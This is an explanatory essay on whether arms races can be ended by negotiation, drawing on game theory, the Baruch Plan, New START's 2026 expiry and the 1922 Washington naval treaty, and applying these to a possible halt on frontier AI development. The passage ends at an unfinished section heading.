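# Whether an arms race can be ended by negotiation, and what a lasting halt to a strategic technology requires

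## What a halt is and what keeps one in force

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build, test or improve a weapon largely because the other side is doing the same. Governments have tried to end such contests by negotiation for at least a century. The great naval powers agreed in 1922 to stop building battleships, Washington, London and Moscow agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and most states have since agreed to give up biological and chemical weapons. Some of these agreements lasted for decades, but others collapsed within a few years. Since 2023, some researchers have wanted a similar agreement for the most capable AI systems.

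Agreeing to a temporary pause is different from agreeing to a halt that will last, though the two are easily confused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an appeal of each kind, both from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 it asked for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Goodwill can sustain a six-month pause, since not much changes in that time. An open-ended ban lasts only if every party keeps preferring it to breaking it, despite new governments, new discoveries and impatience.

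### Terms

A halt is an agreed or self-imposed stop, of any length, to developing, testing, building or holding a technology. A moratorium is a halt declared temporary, usually without a treaty or inspectors. A sustained halt is one that each party keeps observing, because it sees doing so as in its interest, until the halt has served its purpose. Talks alone are not a halt. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 restrains neither side and has no means of enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats it as confidence-building, not arms control.

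Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A breakout is a rapid move, secret or open, from within the agreement's limits to the forbidden capability. The response window is the time a state has to answer a rival's breakout before the rival's advantage becomes decisive. Many strategic technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what it is for.

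Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Compute is the computing power, in chips, data centres and electricity, that AI systems need. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that training and inference use the same chips. A halt to training alone would therefore leave the hardware needed for a breakout running and earning money.

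### Two pictures of an arms race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of an arms race. In both, each of two states chooses to stop or race. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

| What a state does | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival stops | 5 | 2 |
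| Stops, and so does its rival | 3 | 3 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 1 | 1 |
| Stops while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, the state gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. In the assurance game, the only difference is that racing against a rival that has stopped gets a state 2 instead of 5, so each side prefers to stop if the other does. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. Both states may still race, because neither wants to be the only one that stopped.

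If a state in the assurance game puts the chance that its rival will stop at p, stopping is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so stopping is the better choice when p is above one half. If the payoff for stopping while the rival races, in the last row of the table, were −4 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 83% sure. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes the current rivalry in roughly these terms, with restraint making sense for either power only when it has good enough grounds to believe that the other is under restraint as well.

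The game that states are playing determines what a treaty has to do. In an assurance game, it has to reassure each side that the other has stopped, because then neither has any reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can gain by arming when its rival has stopped, so the treaty also needs some threat behind it. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used both games and found cooperation more likely when states gain little from exploiting the other side and lose little from being exploited, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. States may also be unsure which game they are in. Acharya and Ramsay model this doubt by giving each country only a noisy signal of how much it would gain by defecting alone.

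For AI, the answer may depend on how dangerous governments think the technology is. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races towards superintelligence runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides. If governments rate that harm low, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when the two states are closely matched. If they rate it higher, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which both would rather pause but each fears that the other will keep racing. In the table, if every outcome that involves racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, the payoff of 5 for cheating falls below the 3 for mutual restraint once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 8. However, the paper is a preprint with assumed payoffs, and two of its authors belong to the institute that wants the ban. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the room for a moratorium currently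 seems limited.

### The condition for a lasting halt

Even if the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, as pessimists believe, a lasting halt is possible if the two states face each other repeatedly. Each can then stop racing for as long as the other does, and resume permanently if it catches the other cheating.

Let a state's payoff per period be T if it cheats on a rival that has stopped, R if both hold back, and P if both race. In the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Let δ (delta) be the weight the state gives the next period relative to this one, so δ = 0.9 means the next period counts 90% as much. Let d be the number of periods before the rival detects the cheating and responds.

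A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T for d periods and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d, and rearranging gives the condition:

δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is the one-off gain from cheating as a share of everything the cheater stands to lose once the race resumes. With the table's numbers, it is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and the cheating goes unanswered for six periods, the left-hand side is 0.9^6 = 0.531 and the halt holds. With a delay of seven periods, it is 0.478 and the halt fails. In total, honesty is worth 30 in both cases, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-period delay and 30.9 with a seven-period one. The halt fails in the second case because the inspectors are one period slower, even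 though the two states' intentions are the same.

The limit on delay also depends on the other quantities. If the payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 9, the halt survives a delay of only two periods. If states fear the race more, so that mutual racing is worth −5 instead of 1, the halt survives a delay of fifteen periods. A lopsided bargain is fragile because a state that receives 2 per period instead of 3 has reason to cheat once the delay exceeds two periods. The political scientist James Fearon derived the same condition in continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He also noted that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem.

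Laboratory evidence supports this. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea had pairs of anonymous subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. When players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the minute was divided into eight turns, cooperation was less than half as common, and with a single turn it was close to zero. The subjects weren't states, and they could see a defection as it happened, which states often can't. Still, with the same payoff structure throughout, players cooperated far more when they could respond quickly.

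Besides catching cheats, good enough inspection thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Over the whole future, with the six-period delay, a policy of conditional restraint earns 30 against itself, a policy of always racing earns 28.7 against restraint and 10 against itself, and restraint earns 5.3 against racing. Payoffs in an assurance game have this order. A seventh period of delay turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a workable halt doesn't start itself, because mutual racing is also stable.

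*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the logic to AI. It argues that a state that suddenly defects from an agreement resting on verification would gain little lead, because the other side, once it detects the defection, can immediately drop the agreement too. That seems right as long as the inspection works, but inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival could use in an attack.

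### Where patience does not help

The condition assumes that a cheater who is caught returns to an ordinary race and gets P. That is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build and which the other side can also build. But if a breakout that stays undetected for long enough wins the race outright, the cheater gets 5 while hidden and, say, 5 forever afterwards, against 3 for honesty. No value of δ then makes honesty the better choice, because even a patient state has no later punishment to fear.

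Fearon pointed out that conditional retaliation stops working when a move today shifts the future balance of power, because the injured party may no longer be able to retaliate. Tingley found that patience can even make conflict more likely when the bargaining parties' relative strength is shifting, because a party that expects to become weaker has more reason to choose conflict now if it cares more about the future. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but the side about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

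So a halt on a decisive technology must meet the δ^d condition, and detection and reply together must also take less time than the response window. Gan argues that for AI this window shrinks during a pause, because installed compute keeps growing.

The end date is another weak point. Suppose two states in a prisoner's dilemma agree to stop for exactly ten years. In the tenth year neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they also cheat in the ninth year, because complying then can't secure cooperation in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Game Theory 101's *Perhaps repeated interactions can solve the prisoner’s dilemma…* concludes that repeated play can sustain cooperation only if states don't know when it will end. A delay in detection makes things worse, because any breach that begins within the last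 d periods goes unanswered, even if neither state reasons backwards.

It is less clear how much this unravelling matters. Fearon gave it little practical weight, because it depends on fine details, such as both sides knowing the last day and each knowing that the other knows it. Subjects in Friedman and Oprea's experiment cooperated at high rates in games with a fixed length of one minute. In an assurance game a last day does no damage, because each side's best reply to the other stopping is to stop too, on that day as on any other. A fixed expiry date does weaken a halt between states that would each gain by cheating, and more so where detection is slow. If a halt instead ends when some condition is met, the states have no known last day to reason back from.

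### Why a longer halt is harder to agree on

Fearon showed why negotiators should not simply aim for the longest halt they can get. Before states can enforce an agreement they have to choose one, and there are nearly always several possible agreements, each better for one side than the other. A long future makes any of them easier to enforce, but it also makes both sides hold out for the one they prefer, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

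He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states each prefer a different deal, both incur losses every day until they agree, and the first to give in gets the worse terms. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even when the bargaining is at its least efficient, the two sides settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. If leaders discount by 5% instead, the same formula gives an average wait of two years, and at 1% it gives ten. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay in detection that a deal can withstand, but it also doubles the time the parties take to sign it.

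The result also applies to a halt of limited length. The shorter the period in which the parties can gain from cooperating, the sooner they settle, because they have less reason to spend that time fighting over terms.

Fearon's main illustration is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Poor monitoring was also an obstacle in those years, but Dulles was holding out for better terms. Even after reconnaissance satellites made monitoring easier, the strategic arms talks that produced the treaties of 1972 stalled over which missiles to count and what limits to set.

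Fearon acknowledged weaknesses in the theory. The result assumes that states choose between two fixed deals. If they can offer any compromise they like and know each other's costs, the standard models predict immediate agreement however long the future is. If they are unsure of each other's costs, delay may or may not return. He offered broad comparisons rather than a systematic test because leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure. The weaker claim, that a longer deal raises the stakes of its terms, seems hard to dispute.

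It also fits more recent diplomacy. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that the great powers are not seriously open to a deal at present, so the technical problems of enforcement are secondary. Leaders don't feel harmed by the lack of an agreement, and each fears that looking eager would invite the other to demand concessions elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty may also want it to last for different lengths of time. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes between supporters who see a treaty as a step towards disarmament, those who want a permanent fix for a dangerous weapon, and those who want an advantage over a rival. It finds that successful treaties have often served all three groups at once, with some benefiting early and others late.

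A short halt and a lasting one therefore require different negotiations. The parties to a six-month moratorium can leave most of the terms vague, since neither will suffer for long under a bad bargain, and they may need little inspection if a breakout takes longer than six months. Parties to a halt of decades have to settle who stops at what level, who inspects whom, and what happens when one side's position improves. Fearon warns that agreement can also come too easily, because states that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain hard and may sign something vague for the political credit.

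## The argument that some arms races cannot be negotiated away

People who say an arms race cannot be ended by negotiation may mean four different things. They may mean that no deal exists, because at least one side prefers racing to any terms the other would accept. They may mean that acceptable terms exist but nobody could enforce them, or that inspectors could enforce them only with access that would endanger the state they inspect. Or they may mean only that the governments in power are unwilling to make a deal. Diplomats can do nothing in the first case until one side's aims change, but in the others they can work on enforcement, inspection or timing.

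The claim that no deal exists is harder to defend than it sounds. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides want, before any war there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80.

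Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may bluff about their strength or resolve, they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, or they may face a commitment problem, meaning that they can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Suppose the weaker state is arming and will soon have a 60% chance of winning. It could promise to keep accepting 30 of the 100 at stake, a split both states would prefer to war now. But once it has armed, war will be worth 50 to it after costs, so it will demand at least 50. The stronger state can foresee this and may prefer to fight today, while war is still worth 60 to it.

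Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply the same reasoning to arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. If two rivals agreed to the outcome their arms race would produce, both could save the money they would have spent on the race. Anyone who thinks a race can't be negotiated away therefore has to explain what stops the rivals from agreeing.

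### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to negotiate away nuclear weapons began when only the United States had them. Early in 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, but a panel of consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because reactors and enrichment plants can serve both civilian and military purposes, so inspectors of nationally owned plants would have to judge each government's intentions.

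The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. Nations would keep only safer activities, such as research with radioactive isotopes. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not need to determine its purpose. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

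President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the international authority but added that violators must face swift punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, then about nine weapons, only after the control system was working. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. His objection had merit, because only war could have punished a great power determined to cheat, with or without a veto.

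Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first and a system of control later. His convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and oblige its parties to destroy existing stocks within three months of its entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

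The dispute over which step came first was a commitment problem, because whoever moved first had to rely on the other's promise to follow. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories, which were in fact working on a bomb. Inspection also carried a risk for the Soviet Union, a very secretive state, because foreign surveyors looking for uranium would have learned a good deal about its industry and defences.

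Historians disagree about whether any terms would have worked. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes Stalin as determined to break the American monopoly with a bomb of his own. If he would have refused every American offer, no deal was possible. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), found both governments unprepared to take the risks that the other required. Others, including Melvyn Leffler, have questioned whether Washington's offer was serious.

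There is good evidence for Holloway's reading. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his spies had already obtained an American bomb design. But nobody knows what he would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm first, because they never did. The record shows fairly clearly that neither side could trust the other's proposed order of steps. Probably no acceptable deal existed, but that is harder to prove.

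### Too little inspection and too much

Coe and Vaynman built a model in which one state may arm and another watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers the other state a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to start arming in secret, which costs money and may fail. In a deal, the watcher offers a larger share if the other state doesn't arm, and withdraws the offer if it detects cheating.

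An arms control deal needs enough inspection to make cheating not worth the risk. The amount depends on how quickly a secret programme could succeed, how far success would shift the balance of power, and how easily the work could pass as civilian. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when the cheater already has a hundred.

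However, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. If the inspecting state learns enough, it may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement, so the other state refuses to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

Suppose inspectors must catch 60% of violations to deter cheating. If the inspecting state would be tempted to attack only when its access let it catch more than 80%, the two states can agree on any level between 60% and 80%. If the temptation begins at 50%, no level works. A state may therefore refuse inspection to hide its weaknesses, even if it isn't cheating.

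The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon was. The inspecting state would learn of any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, having saved money in the meantime. On this view, many deals that look unenforceable only lack a safe form of inspection. But the argument assumes that the inspecting state loses nothing by waiting. A state that has closed its weapons factories and let its engineers go can't respond as fast as one that never stopped.

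Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of the three cases that Coe and Vaynman examine. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside the country. It had missed much of the earlier nuclear programme, and inspectors learned of many hidden elements only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

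Convincing Washington would have required inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

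Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too strong. An American government already trying to remove Saddam might have rejected even a clean report, so the evidence explains Iraq's refusals better than it explains the decision to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscripts could quickly become soldiers, and factories that made airliners could make bombers, so only intrusive inspection could have verified limits on them. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and British and French officials believed this had worked. But Britain would not accept similar inspections itself. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the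 "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how weak Britain was, it might stop trusting the British promise to defend it against Germany.

According to a 1951 CIA report, the superpowers faced a dilemma because more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors on the ground because it covered smaller, mobile missiles that satellites could not reliably track.

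In the INF talks, inspection became acceptable to both governments without either needing to trust the other more. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, but American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

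The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases for their variety, not at random. But the INF talks are good evidence that the danger of inspection need not be a permanent obstacle, because better procedures greatly reduced it within a few years. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying might also reduce the danger, if both sides believed that no spy could infiltrate it.

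### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control is paradoxical because it is available only when nobody needs it. States hostile enough to need limits on their weapons are too hostile to agree on them, while friendly states could agree easily but have no reason to.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to China and Russia. He argues that the United States wants stability to preserve the existing world order, while Beijing and Moscow are building weapons to overturn it. He thinks a treaty would therefore address only a symptom of the conflict and that, in the terms above, no deal exists. He favours keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning talks into negotiations, since some disputes are unbridgeable.

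Trachtenberg's historical evidence is that the Soviet Union used treaties to gain an advantage. After the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, American officials expected Moscow to see less need for large offensive forces, but Moscow then carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American weapons. He also points to repeated violations, including the Russian breach of the INF Treaty that led Washington to withdraw from it during Trump's first term.

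These examples show that treaties don't turn rivals into partners and that some American officials expected too much of them, but not that the treaties were worthless. The Soviet build-up might have been larger without the ABM Treaty, and the INF Treaty led the two sides to destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991, long before it collapsed. The argument also has a gap, because two states can disagree completely about who should lead the world and still both prefer to compete at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman note that even a government determined to have nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible.

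### How enemies come to agree

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their theory on that shared interest. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Neither side has to give up its ambitions. Two enemies may each want to win a crisis and still want to avoid a war that starts with a false alarm.

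History does not fit Gray's paradox very well. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, observe that states have signed agreements in good times and bad, and that Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty amid serious tension. At the time, the Soviet Union had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty and developed a missile that broke the terms of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on strategic weapons. The two sides didn't resolve these violations until 1989, two years after they signed the INF Treaty. On this account, negotiators need to believe that the other side also gains from a deal, but they don't need to trust it to comply.

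In *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman has since tried to explain when enemies do agree. Vaynman finds about 225 arms control agreements, starting with the earliest identifiable one in 1713. That is slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count is evidence against the idea that such agreements hardly ever happen, but it includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it doesn't measure how often rivals freely limit themselves.

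Her explanation is that political upheaval inside a country creates openings for agreement. New leaders, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest make foreign governments less sure of what they thought they knew about the country. States that had relied on an informal understanding now want it in writing, with light reporting to check on each other. Those that had expected only cheating may decide a deal is worth the risk, but only if it includes intrusive inspection.

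A hypothetical example shows why the second group needs both the doubt and the inspectors. Suppose a state gains 3 from a deal if its rival is honest and loses 5 if the rival cheats. If the state is 90% sure that the rival will cheat, the deal is worth −4.2 on average. If an upheaval lowers that to 50%, the deal is worth −1, so the state still refuses. Now suppose inspectors catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 1. At 50%, the deal is worth +1, so the state signs. At 90%, the deal would be worth −0.6 even with the inspectors.

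The INF talks are again the main example. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, advisers to Mikhail Gorbachev had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, but she acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce and that she infers part of it.

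She also assumes that rivals can gain from restraint, which Trachtenberg denies, so her theory can't refute him directly. But it does weaken any prediction based on how hostile two governments are today. In 1983, when the first round of INF talks collapsed, few people would have predicted the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed four years later.

### New START after February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that the treaty let each country deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and inspect the other's facilities up to 18 times a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020. In 2023 Russia refused to readmit inspectors and stopped exchanging data, although Fox News' *No limits,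 no inspections* (2026) notes that both governments said they still observed the numerical limits.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that Donald Trump eventually declined, calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, gave a more strategic reason, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up and the shorter-range Russian weapons that New START did not cover.

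Russia's envoy in Geneva told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the United States had let New START lapse because it wanted to be free to use its nuclear potential (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). The envoy had an obvious interest in leaving out Russia's own suspension of inspections.

The two governments also disagree about whose weapons the next treaty should count, and each wants to include those of the other's partners. Washington wants China in the treaty, and Moscow says Britain and France should then join too. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Kommersant's *Три в уме*, Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290 and Britain 225. Russia and China together have about 5,000, against 3,700 for the United States alone. Adding the British and French weapons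 brings the Western total to about 4,200, close to Russia's own.

Little has happened since the treaty expired. In February, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further offers (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

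Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

The main obstacle to keeping New START's limits seems to have been unwillingness rather than enforcement. For three years both governments claimed to be keeping to the limits without inspectors, and each could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, though not the warheads on each missile. Putin's offer would have continued that arrangement, but Washington turned it down because it no longer wanted a treaty that left out China.

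Whether the unwillingness will last depends partly on the cost of an arms race. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argued that a three-way race would leave all three powers worse off and urged Washington to accept the one-year extension. The United States alone has committed about $1.7 trillion over 30 years to modernising its nuclear forces. Trachtenberg would reply that China is building weapons to displace the United States and won't trade them away to save money.

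China says it will join only after the United States and Russia have made substantial cuts. That may be a pretext, but the two countries could test it by offering cuts. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and by then Beijing will find it harder to argue that its arsenal is too small to limit.

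## The battleship-building holiday of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. A second treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. The halt did not depend on inspectors because, as Coe and Vaynman noted, spies could count large warships in the shipyards, and it collapsed for reasons other than a lack of inspection.

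The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations on the first day of the conference by reading out a list of ships to scrap. He argued in the speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), that one building programme always leads to another, so the competition has to end outright. He proposed that the United States scrap 15 ships it was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* put the American offer at 845,740 tons.

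The final terms were slightly milder. The last column of the table gives the tonnage each navy actually gave up, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

| Country | Treaty limit on capital ships (tons) | Ships to give up under Hughes's proposal | Tons given up under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 new, 15 old | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 4 new, 19 old | 591,000 |
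| Japan | 315,000 | 7 new, 10 old, and 8 more only planned | 415,000 |

The treaty limited France and Italy to 175,000 tons each and capped any new capital ship at 35,000 tons (full text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The holiday had exceptions. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped, while the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two. France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927.

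The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, and the Americans insisted on 60%. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% on condition that the United States and Britain did not strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway.

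### Why each government signed

The naval historian John Maurer describes the financial pressure in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Japan's economy shrank by more than 8% that year, and Katō, who had championed the build-up, admitted that the country could not keep it going. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in the same year. Its prime minister, David Lloyd George, also feared that Washington would respond to a naval race by demanding harsher terms on Britain's war debts. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) add in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that France and Italy had extensive war damage to repair.

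The United States could best afford a race, but it was in recession too, and Congress voted overwhelmingly for talks on cutting naval spending. President Harding had wanted to finish the building programme. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist off the record that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race in earnest. With American ships already under construction, the threat was believable, so Britain and Japan had to compare the treaty with a race they expected to lose.

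In the condition for a lasting halt, all this lowered P, the payoff when everyone races, so the holiday could survive slower detection.

### Verification without inspectors

The treaty named every capital ship each navy could keep, so any battleship that was neither on the list nor a permitted replacement was a violation. Governments had to tell each other the size of each replacement and the dates they authorised it, laid its keel and finished it, but they had no right to enter each other's shipyards.

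A navy that broke the treaty's limits would have gained an advantage slowly. Under the ordinary rules, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and lay the new keel after 17, which implies about three years of building. Suppose a navy secretly started a 35,000-ton battleship and a rival noticed after a year. The rival could start its own and finish a year later, and during that year the cheater would be ahead by one ship, equal to a fifteenth of the American limit. One illegal ship would have raised Japan from 60% of the American limit to 67%, and two would have raised it to 73%, so Japan would have had to hide two battleships to pass the 70% its planners wanted.

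A commentary in 19FortyFive calls battleships "easy to define and hard to hide", and a small staff could keep watch on them. The US Office of Naval Intelligence had only 42 people in 1920. Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* describes how American naval attachés in Tokyo read the press, visited dockyards when they could and questioned travellers. Published Japanese material supplied 95% of the information naval intelligence wanted. But before the conference, the office admitted it did not know how many ships Japan was building. Counting became straightforward only after the treaty fixed what each navy could have.

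Observers could count ships, but they could not tell by eye whether a ship displaced 10,000 tons or 11,000. This mattered because the treaty measured ships by displacement, their weight when ready for sea but without fuel. According to Munson, Japan's navy ministry issued deceptive figures, and American intelligence could not work out how far they were from the truth. Italy also cheated. Its Zara-class cruisers, which Somogyi and Blanton list among the ships that broke the limits, displaced more than 11,000 tons, above the 10,000-ton maximum for a cruiser.

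An overweight ship can carry thicker armour or more guns, which matters in a battle between two cruisers. But an excess of 10% or 15% on a few ships could not overturn a balance measured in hundreds of thousands of tons. Inspection was good enough for the main limit, though not for every clause.

### Where the competition went

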